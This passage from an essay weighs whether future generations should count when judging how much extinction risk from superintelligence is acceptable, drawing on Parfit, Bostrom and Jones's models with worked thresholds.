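So far *L* has mostly covered people alive today. Extinction would also prevent any later generations from existing, and including them could make *L* thousands of times larger.

The philosopher Derek Parfit gave a well-known argument for doing so. He compared peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity and a war that kills everyone. He thought most people would see the larger difference between peace and the first war, but he believed the difference between the two wars was much greater, because only the second ends human history. Jones's models don't account for this additional loss. He points out that they treat the certain death of 10% of the population as equivalent to a 10% chance of extinction, since each person has a 10% chance of dying either way. Many people feel the two are not equivalent, and he says this could lead to more cautious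 cut-offs.

The case against counting nonexistence as a loss is that a loss needs someone to suffer it. A person who dies at 30 loses decades of life, but someone who is never conceived doesn't exist to lose anything. Bostrom adopts roughly this stance in the 2026 paper, without presenting it as the whole of ethics. In a discussion of the post *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, someone defending its approach replied that this isn't necessarily the right stance all things considered. Taken strictly, the stance has an awkward consequence of its own, since it gives no weight to people who will be born in 2100, even if today's choices are certain to make their lives miserable.

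Including future people can raise the threshold rather than push it towards zero, because they belong in *G* as well. When Jones gives the future more weight, the cut-off for a singularity with *γ* = 2 falls from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI leaves lifespans unchanged. If AI halves the death rate, the cut-off rises from 30% to 91%, since all later generations would live longer too.

Future generations also face dangers other than AI. Suppose that without superintelligence there is a 5% chance that war or an engineered disease ends humanity, and that a successful superintelligence would cut this to 1%. Someone who cares only about humanity's survival should then proceed if

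$$p+(1-p)\times1\%<5\%$$

which means a *p* below about 4%. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* similarly finds that risks of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should be willing to accept more.

The two views differ most over waiting. Most people alive today would die during a 50-year delay, before the benefits arrive. But 50 years is almost nothing for a humanity that might last a million years, and even a small reduction in the risk of extinction would justify the wait. Bostrom made the second argument himself in 2003, when he counted future people and found that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely.
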